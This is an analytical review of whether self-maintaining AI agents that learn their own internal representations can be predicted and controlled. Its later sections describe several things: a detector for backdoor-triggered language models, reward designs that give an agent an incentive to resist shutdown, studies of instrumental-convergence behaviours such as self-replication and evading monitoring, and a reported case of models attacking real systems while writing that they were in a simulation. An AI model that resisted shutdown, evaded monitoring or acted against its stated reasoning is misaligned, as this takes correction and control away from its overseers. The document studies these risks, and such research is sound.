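# Predictability and controllability of AI systems that build their own internal representations of the world

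## Self-maintaining systems and their internal representations

A self-maintaining system acts to keep its internal variables, such as stored energy or temperature, within the range in which it continues to function. Animals do this when they eat, drink or move into the shade. Some artificial agents do the same. They sense their own condition along with their surroundings, and they learn by trial and error which actions keep them in working order. As they learn, they form internal states that carry information about the world, such as where to recharge or what tends to follow a warning signal. Engineers do not write these states by hand, which raises the question of whether people can find out what a machine has learned about keeping itself working, and whether they can act on what they find.

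Few machines in use today maintain themselves. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of designs for self-regulating machines, Candia-Rivera (2026) observes that artificial agents typically lack such regulation and rely on objectives that people set. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have mostly studied language models, image classifiers and game-playing programs. Their definitions and methods apply fairly well to self-maintaining machines, but each finding needs a separate argument that it applies too.

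### Homeostasis and the drive formula

In biology, *homeostasis* is the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow bounds. For a machine, Candia-Rivera suggests variables such as available energy, heat, mechanical load and strain on the motors. Measurements of these variables become part of self-maintenance only when they affect what the machine does next, so a battery gauge that only reports to a technician is telemetry.

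A homeostatic agent is an artificial agent that earns reward for keeping such variables near set values. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form. They started from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Ordinarily the designer decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin derived it from the state of the body instead. Write $h_i$ for the present value of internal variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ for its set value. The *drive* $D$ is the distance between the two, taken over all the variables:

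$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The reward at each step is the fall in drive, $r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$. The exponents $m$ and $n$ are free parameters. With both at 2 the drive is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, state in their later account of the theory. (Keramati and Gutkin attach that description to $m = n = 1$, which looks like a slip, since that setting simply adds up the absolute deviations.)

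An agent has set values of 10 for energy and 37 for temperature, and its current state is (6, 34). It is 4 short on energy and 3 short on temperature, so its drive is $D = \sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$. A meal adds 4 units of energy, which moves the agent to (10, 34), lowers the drive to 3, and gives a reward of +2. A second identical meal raises energy to 14, which brings the drive back to 5 and gives a reward of −2.

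The meal is the same, but its value has reversed, so someone who observes only the food and the agent's position relative to it cannot predict whether the agent will approach. The meal's value also depends on temperature, not just energy. If the temperature had been 37 from the start, the first meal would have reduced the drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of +4 rather than +2, because a deviation in one need lowers the value of satisfying another.

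The result also depends on what the designer counts as a deviation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes a one-sided version, which counts shortfalls and ignores excess, on the reasoning that a sated agent would not work to make itself hungry again. The two meals then come out differently:

| What the drive measures | Start (6, 34) | After one meal (10, 34) | After two meals (14, 34) | Rewards |
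|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 5 | 3 | 5 | +2, then −2 |
| Sum of absolute deviations | 7 | 3 | 7 | +4, then −4 |
| Sum of shortfalls only | 7 | 3 | 3 | +4, then 0 |

In every row, the value of the food depends on the agent's inner state. The formula determines whether the agent avoids the surplus meal or is indifferent to it.

These agents do not simply grab the next available fall in drive. They maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because each reward is a difference between two drives, the sum rearranges neatly:

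$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

Nothing the agent does can alter $D_0$, the drive at the start. So the behaviour that collects the most reward is exactly the behaviour that keeps the discounted deviations smallest, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central result. It fails without discounting. The total over a finite run is then just the starting drive minus the final one, and a run that passes through near-starvation scores as well as a steady one that ends at the same drive. (The agent that ate both meals has a total of zero, the same as if it had eaten neither.)

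A designer who writes such a reward therefore knows what the training favours. The drive formula plus a reading of the internal variables would be enough to predict the agent in the case of the two meals, but not in general. An animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin set out to explain shows why. The experimenters gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented a distinctive cue beforehand. On the first day temperature dropped markedly, but over eight days the drop faded. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated homeostatic agent that could choose between a warming response and doing nothing learned the same behaviour.

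When the cue appears, body temperature is still near its set value, so there is almost no drive to reduce. Even a perfect measurement of the body at that moment gives no indication of the warming that follows. A learned connection between the cue and the coming cold produces the warming, so an observer would also need to know about that connection to predict it.

Learned or inherited estimates can also be wrong. In the theory, an animal values food by the effect on its body that it estimates from the taste, not by the actual effect. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories but whose sweetness leads the animal to overestimate how much need it will relieve.

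### Representations and world models

When people talk about a system's representations, they mean things like the link between cue and cold, or between sweetness and calories. A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how demanding the definition of representation should be. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the term. On the loosest usage, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that some later stage could read. The strictest requires that the state actually affect later stages. Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages,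 since different research projects need different ones. For prediction and control, the strictest is the right one. If a robot has an internal state that correlates with the position of its charger but influences nothing, altering that state will not change where the robot goes, and a forecast based on it may fail as soon as the correlation ends.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. For example, saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. An animal's response to its sweetness counts as a mistake only if that response is supposed to track calories rather than sweetness.

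A *world model* is a more ambitious representation, of how the environment changes, including how it responds to the system's own actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a careful definition of when a neural network has something like this. Its running example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner with a camera that looks at a real living room and a network that turns the images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps the activity partway through the network to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan.

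Let $\alpha$ be the camera, which turns the world $W$ into input $X$, and let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns $X$ into internal activity $Z$. Let $g$ be a simple readout from $Z$ to the floor plan $M$, and $\varphi_1$ the direct description of the room as a floor plan. The condition is that $\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$, which means that the camera, network and readout together produce the same floor plan as describing the room directly. The readout must be simple because otherwise $g$ could be a second network that works out the floor plan by itself, and almost any network would meet the condition.

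Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude cases that pass for uninteresting reasons. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Raw counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social structure, so finding such a picture inside a language model does not show that the network built it. The same problem arises with sensor data. Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system with $n$ dimensions, so an agent that receives a history of readings may already have much of its "model" in its input.

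The world model is *emergent* if it cannot be read from the output just as simply. A representation of sentiment inside a network whose only task is to report sentiment would therefore not count. The model is *causal* if some part of the output depends on it, and *causally complete* if it fully determines the output. Li and colleagues think causal completeness is possible for small networks on artificial tasks but unlikely for systems like ChatGPT. A world model is *local* if it operates only in some situations, and they suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems.

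Li and colleagues' definition concerns what is inside the network, not how well it performs. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table, and it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. Similarly, never running out of energy doesn't show that an agent has a model of its surroundings. (Separate theorems address whether reliable self-maintenance requires one.) The definition also covers only the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. A floor plan with the charger marked on it would satisfy the definition, which doesn't require knowing that driving to the charger will refill the battery. For a self-maintaining agent, that knowledge is more important than the floor plan.

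### Probes and interventions

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal states and computations. Its most common tool is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of an English–French translator carries information about the language of the input. Researchers feed the layer's activity to a probe, which classifies the input as English or French. They adjust the probe after each mistake until its error stops falling. If the layer carried no information about the input's language, the error would stay high.

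Probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random, untrained connections, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out, so a probe's score means little without a baseline. Even a well-controlled score shows only that the information is present. For example, if one half of a layer contains the floor plan but the rest of the network takes input only from the other half, a probe can recover the plan even though it has no effect on what the robot does.

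To test whether a system uses a representation, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change an internal state and see whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on an image network they had trained to count from one to ten black shapes, which it did without error. For the intervention, they copied internal activity from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, yet copying the activity in those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying the activity for one object from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image changed the answer from one to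 two.

So the probe picked out states that no longer mattered and gave low scores to states that did. This was one small network on artificial images, and the pattern held across the 20 image pairs that Huang and Chang tried. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes similar findings from work on language, where researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured the damage. The probe's performance need not match how much the network relied on that information.

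Li and colleagues illustrate their causal condition with a clearer case, the "sentiment neuron". Researchers had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held the unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role, with unclear results. Even if the neuron does control tone, it does not determine the next character.

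Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that an intervention on internal activity can affect several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route. A successful intervention is good evidence that an internal state has influence, but it does not explain how the system works.

None of the networks in these experiments maintains itself. The corresponding test on a homeostatic agent would be to copy its internal activity from a moment when it is short of energy into a moment when it is full, and see whether it turns towards the food.

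### Predictability, controllability and oversight

*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, including in untested situations. *Controllability* is how reliably people can redirect, correct or stop it. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because understanding a system often helps with both.

Suppose a homeostatic rover is surveying a valley out of radio range. Its builders can predict that it will stop surveying and drive to its charger when the battery gets low, and roughly when this will happen, but they cannot intervene. A strong chess program is the reverse. Its opponent can close the program at any time but cannot predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program.

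Interpretability methods can help with prediction but not much with control, or the reverse. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector measured the model's internal activity along a single direction and separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Barez and colleagues accept this as a useful warning, since a detector can work if the information is present, even if it doesn't show how the model uses that information. But detection does not improve the model's behaviour. Steering gives some control but is hard to predict. Researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way, for example towards refusing requests. This often works, but a pattern that works on one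 model or task may fail on another, so success inside the tested range gives little assurance outside it.

*Oversight* is people's ability to monitor, test and stop a system. The trigger detector is a tool for monitoring, and interventions are used mostly for testing. People may be able to stop a system without understanding its internals, as with the chess program, provided that someone knows when to stop it and the switch works.

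### Which systems are at issue

Homeostatic agents are the central case. Yoshida and colleagues report that researchers have extended the approach from simple simulations to agents that learn from camera images, to continuous movement and to physical robots. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a typical simulated agent. The agent sees the 9-by-11 grid of squares around it, along with its own levels of health, food, water and fatigue. It earns reward by keeping its needs in balance and staying away from predators. An episode can last 100,000 steps, though even very competent agents usually die sooner. At every step, the experimenters record the network's entire recurrent state (the memory it carries from one step to the next) to compare it with the agent's behavior.

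An agent can have a drive formula without maintaining itself in the full sense. In the example of the two meals, the agent functions as well at a drive of 5 as at 0, and the drive matters only because the designer put it into the reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses a stricter arrangement, which it calls vulnerability, where the worse the agent's internal state gets, the less able the agent is to improve it. Internal stability is also central to active inference, a related framework in which agents act to keep surprise low.

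Evolved agents are another group. A program varies a population of controllers over many generations and keeps those that score best, so selection rather than a designer shapes their internal states. Some of these agents are self-maintaining, because their score depends on staying in working order. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) studied evolved agents that gathered information to reach a decision. It measured representation as the information that internal states hold about the environment beyond what the sensors currently supply. By this measure, representations increased over an agent's lifetime. Understanding how the networks worked was harder than measuring their representations. One type of network can be written down as a set of logical rules, but a reader may still find the logic opaque.

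The last group consists of living neurons grown in a dish and connected to a computer, which stimulates the cells and translates their activity into actions in a simulated setting. The cells are self-maintaining in the biological sense because they have to keep themselves alive whatever the task is, but their behaviour in the simulation does not necessarily help them do so.

Language models and game-playing agents are not self-maintaining systems. A language model has no energy store to run down, and its training does not reward it for staying in working order. But both build internal representations, sometimes elaborate ones, and most of the evidence about whether people can read such representations comes from them. As with a homeostatic agent, training shapes a language model's internal states, and nobody specifies in advance what they will be.

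## The case that such systems will be hard to understand and control

The argument that people will struggle to understand and control self-maintaining systems rests on three claims. First, a system that maintains itself has its own goal of staying in working order, whatever task people give it. Second, what it needs for that goal determines which differences in its surroundings it registers. Third, because its needs are not human needs, it may register differences that people have no words for. If these claims are true, anyone who reads the system's internal states will find categories that do not translate into human terms, and anyone who tries to redirect or stop it will be working against a goal that nobody assigned.

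The claims come from separate literatures, and it is quite possible to accept one of them and reject the next.

### A goal of its own

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks that people who worry about uncontrollable machines should focus on agency rather than, as they usually do, on high intelligence. Intelligence does not by itself motivate anything. Independent behaviour comes from agency, which Hossaini defines as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, and which people have observed only in living things. A virus and a bacterium both carry genetic information, but the virus is inert outside a host cell, while the bacterium takes in energy and uses it to maintain itself and reproduce. Evolution produced agency of this sort long before it produced intelligence.

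On this view, the danger is a "biodigital agent", a machine that seeks energy from its surroundings and reproduces. It could be invasive and unpredictable even if it were far less intelligent than a human. Hossaini cites experiments in which very simple machines did surprisingly complex things. An artificial network of four neurons, modelled on how bees scan a target in flight, could estimate the number of items in view without any concept of number. In 1998, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its limited vision and movement helped it learn. Hossaini argues that if such a robot could also produce its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

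The argument depends heavily on that "if", because neither machine fuelled itself or reproduced, and most of the unpredictability in Hossaini's account comes from reproduction. Organisms that reproduce alongside other species create environments that nobody foresaw. Computer viruses would become dangerously unpredictable if they mutated spontaneously, which as far as Hossaini knows they do not. Builders can predict fairly well what a machine will do if it looks for energy but does not reproduce, such as the rover that drives to its charger when its battery runs low. Hossaini also warns against confusing simulated traits of life with instinctual drives. A homeostatic agent whose energy level is a number in a reward formula seems to be such a simulation.

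Hossaini therefore proposes engineering standards that limit the ability of machines to take energy directly from the environment, and laws that distinguish mechanical from biological agency. Auditors would also look for anomalous flows of energy and information in digital networks. Hossaini calls this programme the Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, after the search for extraterrestrial signals. If auditors found something, it would be contained using methods from epidemiology. An advantage of these measures is that they can be applied without reading a machine's internal states. But energy is a rough proxy for agency. A rule against harvesting it would cover a solar-powered weather station that learns nothing, and would miss a homeostatic agent that exists only in simulation.

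Enactive cognitive science, which treats mind as continuous with the way organisms keep themselves alive, has a more exact account of what it would take for a goal to belong to a system. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) takes up two conditions that Froese and Ziemke proposed in 2009. The agent must be *autonomous*, in the technical sense that its component processes sustain one another and it falls apart if they stop. It must also be *adaptive*, meaning that it regulates its interactions with the environment to avoid situations in which it would cease to be viable. An agent that met both conditions would have its own point of view on the world, relative to which its actions succeed or fail. For example, a bacterium that swims towards food and away from substances that block its metabolism does well or badly by a standard that does not depend on any observer.

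A homeostatic agent looks adaptive, but it is hard to call autonomous in this sense, because a robot's battery, motors and program do not produce one another. Kiverstein and colleagues concede that engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves. Some researchers have therefore applied the requirement to behaviour instead of the body, and tried to build robots whose patterns of sensing and movement sustain themselves, much as habits do. A self-sustaining habit may not be enough to give a robot a point of view.

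Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that a purely algorithmic system could not be a system of this kind. An organism makes its own parts, and its first goal, to keep existing, arises from that activity. An algorithm does not make or maintain itself, and somebody else supplies its instructions, target and computer. It spends no energy to persist, and its owner can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting how well it works. According to Jaeger, putting it in a robot does not change this, because people have to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

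The objection fits homeostatic agents well. The designer picks the internal variables, their set values and the formula that turns them into reward. If the designer changed the set value for energy from 10 to 3, the retrained agent would work just as hard to stay at 3, whereas an animal's need for food can't be adjusted like that.

Still, Jaeger's argument is less reassuring than it first appears. It concerns whether machines have goals in the full biological sense, and people can find a machine opaque whether or not it does. Jaeger grants that no human being can follow in detail how a model with billions of weights detects correlations, and that an algorithm can surprise people when there is no quicker way to learn its result than to run every step. And if someone did build a machine that manufactured itself, Jaeger's account would make matters worse, since it holds that living things can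 behave in ways that nobody could foresee even in principle. (Jaeger thinks such a machine very unlikely, and expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. Among existing systems, the neurons grown in a dish come closest.)

For prediction and control, it is enough to make the weaker claim that an agent's behaviour depends on its internal variables as well as on the task people set. Homeostatic agents meet this condition by construction, although a designer who wrote down the agent's goal knows what it is.

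### What a system needs and what it notices

Knowing an agent's goal would do little to help us understand or control it if we didn't know how it divides up the world, and the enactive account gives a reason to expect that division to be unfamiliar. Kiverstein and colleagues start from the relevance problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. Anything a system knows might bear on what it should do next, but it cannot search through everything it knows to find out what does. Organisms avoid this problem because their needs already structure the surroundings they perceive. A bacterium, for example, has evolved mechanisms that tell nutrients from toxins, so it doesn't need to sort through all the other chemicals first.

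This could happen in a machine, such as a hypothetical delivery robot that must keep its motors from overheating. Wet carpet, loose gravel and a long ramp all make the motors work hard, so training might lead the robot to treat them alike, by slowing down and stopping to cool. It might treat dry carpet, paving and a level corridor as another group. A person would probably sort the same places by material or slope. A probe trained to find "carpet" in the robot's internal states might therefore perform poorly, even though the robot crosses carpet every day.

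Some evidence that goals shape distinctions in this way comes from networks that do not maintain themselves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which neural networks learned to communicate with one another to complete a shared task. In one experiment, the networks came to represent more strongly the attributes that their shared code distinguished. In another, networks that had first learned human language drifted away from it once researchers trained them on task success alone, though they could still use one another's messages.

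The robot's grouping is odd, but anyone who knows about the motors can describe it as the surfaces that make the motors hot. People may be slow to think of such a category, but they can put it into words once they do. Showing that some categories have no human equivalent at all requires a further argument.

### Distinctions without words

Pierucci and colleagues supply one, for language models. They call a representation that a model uses, and for which humans have no adequate concept, a *xeno-representation*. Let $M$ be the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let $H$ be the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. Refusal, sentiment and location belong to $H$. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

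$$X = M \setminus H$$

Nothing in the definition guarantees that $X$ has any members.

A xeno-representation would differ from ordinary opacity because researchers might know where it sits in the network, measure when it is active and establish what happens when they alter it, yet still be unable to state what it represents. It would also have to be more than a new concept. Anyone who knows what humans and fish are can understand the idea of a mermaid, even though mermaids do not exist. Pierucci and colleagues have in mind something more like the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents both as points in the same internal space, there is a point halfway between them, and people have no idea what it would represent. As they acknowledge, the existence of that point is uninteresting in itself. It would matter only if the model used it.

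Their formal argument counts descriptions. At a given stage of processing a network has an internal state, which is a list of activation values. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all possible states. A property is any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$: the states inside the subset have the property, and the others lack it. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether the symbols belong to English, mathematics or computer code. One can arrange all finite strings in a single numbered list, shortest first, so the properties that have descriptions also fit in a numbered list, $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$

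If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem guarantees that some property is missing from the list. To construct one, choose a sequence of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and let $Q$ contain $z_n$ exactly when $P_n$ does not. Then $Q$ disagrees with every $P_n$ about the state $z_n$, so it appears nowhere. (The sentence that defines $Q$ looks like a description of $Q$. But it relies on a list that pairs each string with its meaning, and the language of the strings cannot express that pairing without contradiction.)

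So there are more properties than descriptions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this argument proves only that undescribable properties are possible, not that any model uses one. Most subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$ group states arbitrarily, and no model tracks them. Pierucci and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether the distinctions a trained model does use fall outside human concepts.

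For real networks the result is weaker still. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so $\mathcal{Z}$ is finite and every property can be described, if only by listing the states it contains. The remaining problem is the length of the description. Ten on–off units have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. There are only about $10^{200}$ strings of up to 100 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, so almost none of the properties has a description that short. But if a later unit in the network computes one of these properties by taking a weighted sum of the ten activations and switching on when it passes a threshold, then eleven numbers, the ten weights and the threshold, describe the property exactly. In general, the description of a property that a network computes need be no longer than a description of the network's own weights and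 wiring.

The argument also fits poorly with the idea of xeno-representations, which it is meant to support. Researchers can study a xeno-representation only if they can locate it, and locating it means describing it. For example, "the states in which activity along this direction exceeds 0.7", with the direction's coordinates written out, is a finite string. Any xeno-representation that someone could find would therefore be on the numbered list, not among the extra properties whose existence follows from Cantor's theorem. A xeno-representation lacks a meaning that people can grasp, and counting strings does not show whether people can grasp a representation's meaning.

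Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument about sampling. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, but this does not show that models contain little else, because familiar concepts are what the researchers look for. They usually choose the concept first. They need labelled examples to train a probe, and when they look for the direction that corresponds to a personality trait, they start with a plain-language description of the trait. Even when a method picks out features without labels, researchers commonly judge it by whether people can label the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of life beyond Earth in a universe with so much room for it.

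This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat the successes of interpretability as a census. It is not evidence that the unsampled part holds anything strange. Language models learn mostly from human text, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences, so Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human categories. (How large it is can only be settled by comparing networks with people.)

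That reason for expecting overlap mostly does not apply to self-maintaining machines. A homeostatic agent that learns from a thermometer, a battery gauge and a strain sensor never encounters a human sentence. Pierucci and colleagues make a related point about electronic noses and artificial touch sensors, which divide up the physical world differently from human senses. But they also cite a network that learned from unlabeled recordings of canary song and arrived at notes, syllables and phrases, which people had already named. By their own argument, though, researchers would have been looking for those units.

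To find a xeno-representation, researchers would look for three signs:

- The internal structure turns up reproducibly across a defined set of contexts.
- Interventions on it change the model's computation or behaviour. Researchers should compare the effect with that of random changes of matching size, and test it on different data from those on which they found the candidate.
- Attempts to say what it represents give weak or unstable answers, even though the structure itself stays stable.

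Researchers already apply tests of reproducibility and causal effect to representations that have names, so only the failure of interpretation marks a candidate as "xeno". That failure depends on how hard people have tried and with what tools. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate with a clear causal role could lose its status if it later turns out to have an ordinary meaning. They present no actual candidate. Their examples are all hypothetical, including a feature that responds alike to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies.

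If some models do contain xeno-representations, people might still be able to control those models. Pierucci and colleagues note that researchers can monitor and alter a structure they cannot name, and recommend that safety researchers develop such controls. Predicting the models' behavior would be harder. An operator who knows only that a certain pattern precedes a certain action can watch for the pattern, but cannot guess which new situations will trigger it. Safety testing has a similar gap, because testers write scenarios for dangers they can name, such as deception or power-seeking.

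The internal cause of a known danger can still be hard to trace. Pierucci and colleagues cite an investigation by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, into several incidents in 2026. Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach real systems belonging to other organisations. One model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Yet making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic cautioned against inferring what the model believed from what it had written. This case is relevant because a fluent explanation in human terms seems to have left out part of what produced the action. However, Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that a xeno-representation was involved, and these models do not maintain themselves.

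### From staying in range to resisting shutdown

The most serious worry about control concerns shutdown. Whether a machine that acts to stay in working order will act against anyone who tries to switch it off depends on the form of its reward, though it seems to follow almost by definition that it will.

Take an agent that earns 1 for every step on which its internal variables are in range, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it expects to stay in range indefinitely, the value of continuing is

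$$\sum_{t \ge 0} 0.99^t = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

The agent receives no reward after shutdown, so shutdown has a value of 0. The agent does better by preventing shutdown whenever it would lose less than 100 in reward by doing so. For example, it would run with overheated motors for fifty steps if it could then carry on as before.

If an agent is rewarded only for reducing its drive, and rewards are not discounted, its total reward over a run is its starting drive minus its final drive. An agent already at its set values starts with a drive of 0, so its total reward can be at most 0. Shutdown also gives it 0, so it gains nothing by continuing. It can gain only while it is in need. At a drive of 5, continuing is worth at most 5, and that incentive is gone once the agent has eaten and warmed up. Discounting does not raise this maximum, because it only subtracts a penalty for deviations along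 the way.

Penalties can reverse the incentive altogether. Suppose the designer pays 0 for each step in range and −1 for each step out of range. This is the first agent's reward with 1 subtracted from every step. As long as nothing can end the run, the subtraction makes no difference to which behaviour is best, because it lowers the value of every course of action by the same 100. Once shutdown is possible it makes a great deal of difference, as it does for an agent that expects to be out of range on one step in ten:

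| Reward | Expected condition | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in range | Always in range | 100 | 0 | Avoid shutdown |
| 1 per step in range | In range on 90% of steps | 90 | 0 | Avoid shutdown |
| Fall in drive, undiscounted | Already at set values | 0 at best | 0 | None to avoid it |
| −1 per step out of range | In range on 90% of steps | −10 | 0 | Seek shutdown |

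*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for universal agents, the idealised agents that theorists use to study intelligence in general. If death is a state with zero reward, such agents avoid it when rewards are positive and seek it when rewards are negative. The paper does not recommend negative rewards as a solution, because an agent that tries to destroy itself is also a safety risk.

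All of these figures assume that reward stops being counted at the moment of shutdown. The designer could instead let the energy variable of a switched-off robot fall from 10 to 0 and count that change in the robot's reward. Shutdown would then raise the drive from 0 to 10 and give a reward of −10, so an agent with the drive-reduction reward would have a reason to resist shutdown after all.

These incentives follow from the reward and do not predict how an agent will behave. They affect behaviour only if the agent has learned what shutdown does and has some way to prevent it. An agent whose trainers never switched it off has had little chance to learn what shutdown does or how to prevent it. An agent may also misjudge the value of an outcome, as the animal does with saccharin, and avoid shutdown when its reward gives it no reason to.

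A system can have such an incentive without being built to maintain itself. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, and illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. In a later version of the argument, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Unplugging the robot, which roboticists often offer as a safeguard, would stop it from winning more games. A robot that plans ahead therefore has a reason to prevent this, purely as a means to winning.

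The chess robot's incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how it is rewarded. Each future win adds to its total, so unplugging it lowers the total it can reach. If it lost a point for every defeat and gained nothing for a win, unplugging it would not lower its total. So a machine can have either self-maintenance or an incentive to resist shutdown without the other. Self-maintenance may still help a machine resist, since an agent with long practice at protecting its power supply has already learned part of what resistance requires.

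*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes these drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how much a short instruction changes such tendencies in language models, using 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-replication and evasion of monitoring. Each prompt ended with an instruction that either encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption or demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. Another language model judged whether the answers proposed or endorsed the behaviour being tested. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the rate was 81.69% with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. For a version of the same size that had not been trained to follow instructions, the rate fell less,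 from 60.00% to 25.35%.

A sentence or two of instruction can therefore be enough to change a model's written answers. But Hoscilowicz measured what models wrote about scenarios, not what they did with access to a real off switch, and cautions against reading intentions into the labels. The study compared two opposed instructions, which does not show how strong the tendency is without either. The method also has no obvious counterpart for a homeostatic agent, which does not read instructions, so its designer would have to change the reward or the training.

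### Predicting a system smarter than its observers

Another argument for pessimism depends only on a system's intelligence, not on its goals or representations. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof, which extends the point about the opponent of a strong chess program, is that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions would be as smart as the system, and by definition no person is.

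The proof rules out predicting *every* decision, but not predicting nearly all of them correctly. It also applies only to what a person can work out unaided. Someone can predict a deterministic program's next move exactly, without becoming any smarter, by running a second copy on the same inputs.

Yampolskiy also acknowledges that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that the outcome can often be predicted. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would play to win. Similarly, one can predict that a self-maintaining machine will keep its internal variables near their set values. That prediction is useful, but it gives little indication of what the machine will do to its surroundings to achieve this.

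Yampolskiy (2020) extends the pessimism about prediction to control, arguing in *On Controllability of AI* that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and contrasts it with a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can verify from its source code and which is "in every sense fully controllable".

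Today's homeostatic agents are far from superintelligent, so neither argument applies to them. But unlike the noughts-and-crosses program, they learn, and what they learn is not written in their source code. A system can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yampolskiy cites the possibility of a machine that is less competent overall than a human but searches a part of the problem that humans find hard to handle. An agent that has spent millions of steps learning how heat, load and charge affect one another could well be such a machine.

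## The case that self-maintenance would make machines easier to understand

Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of machine. They think a machine whose body can fail would have needs much like an animal's, so people would find its behaviour familiar. They argue that people should worry more about powerful machines that need nothing.

### Machines that can come to harm

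In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. They argue that a machine in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as organisms do. In a passage quoted by the entertainment site Nerdist, they propose starting a robot's design by "introducing vulnerability" instead of adding armour or computing power. They expect such machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to work better across a range of environments.

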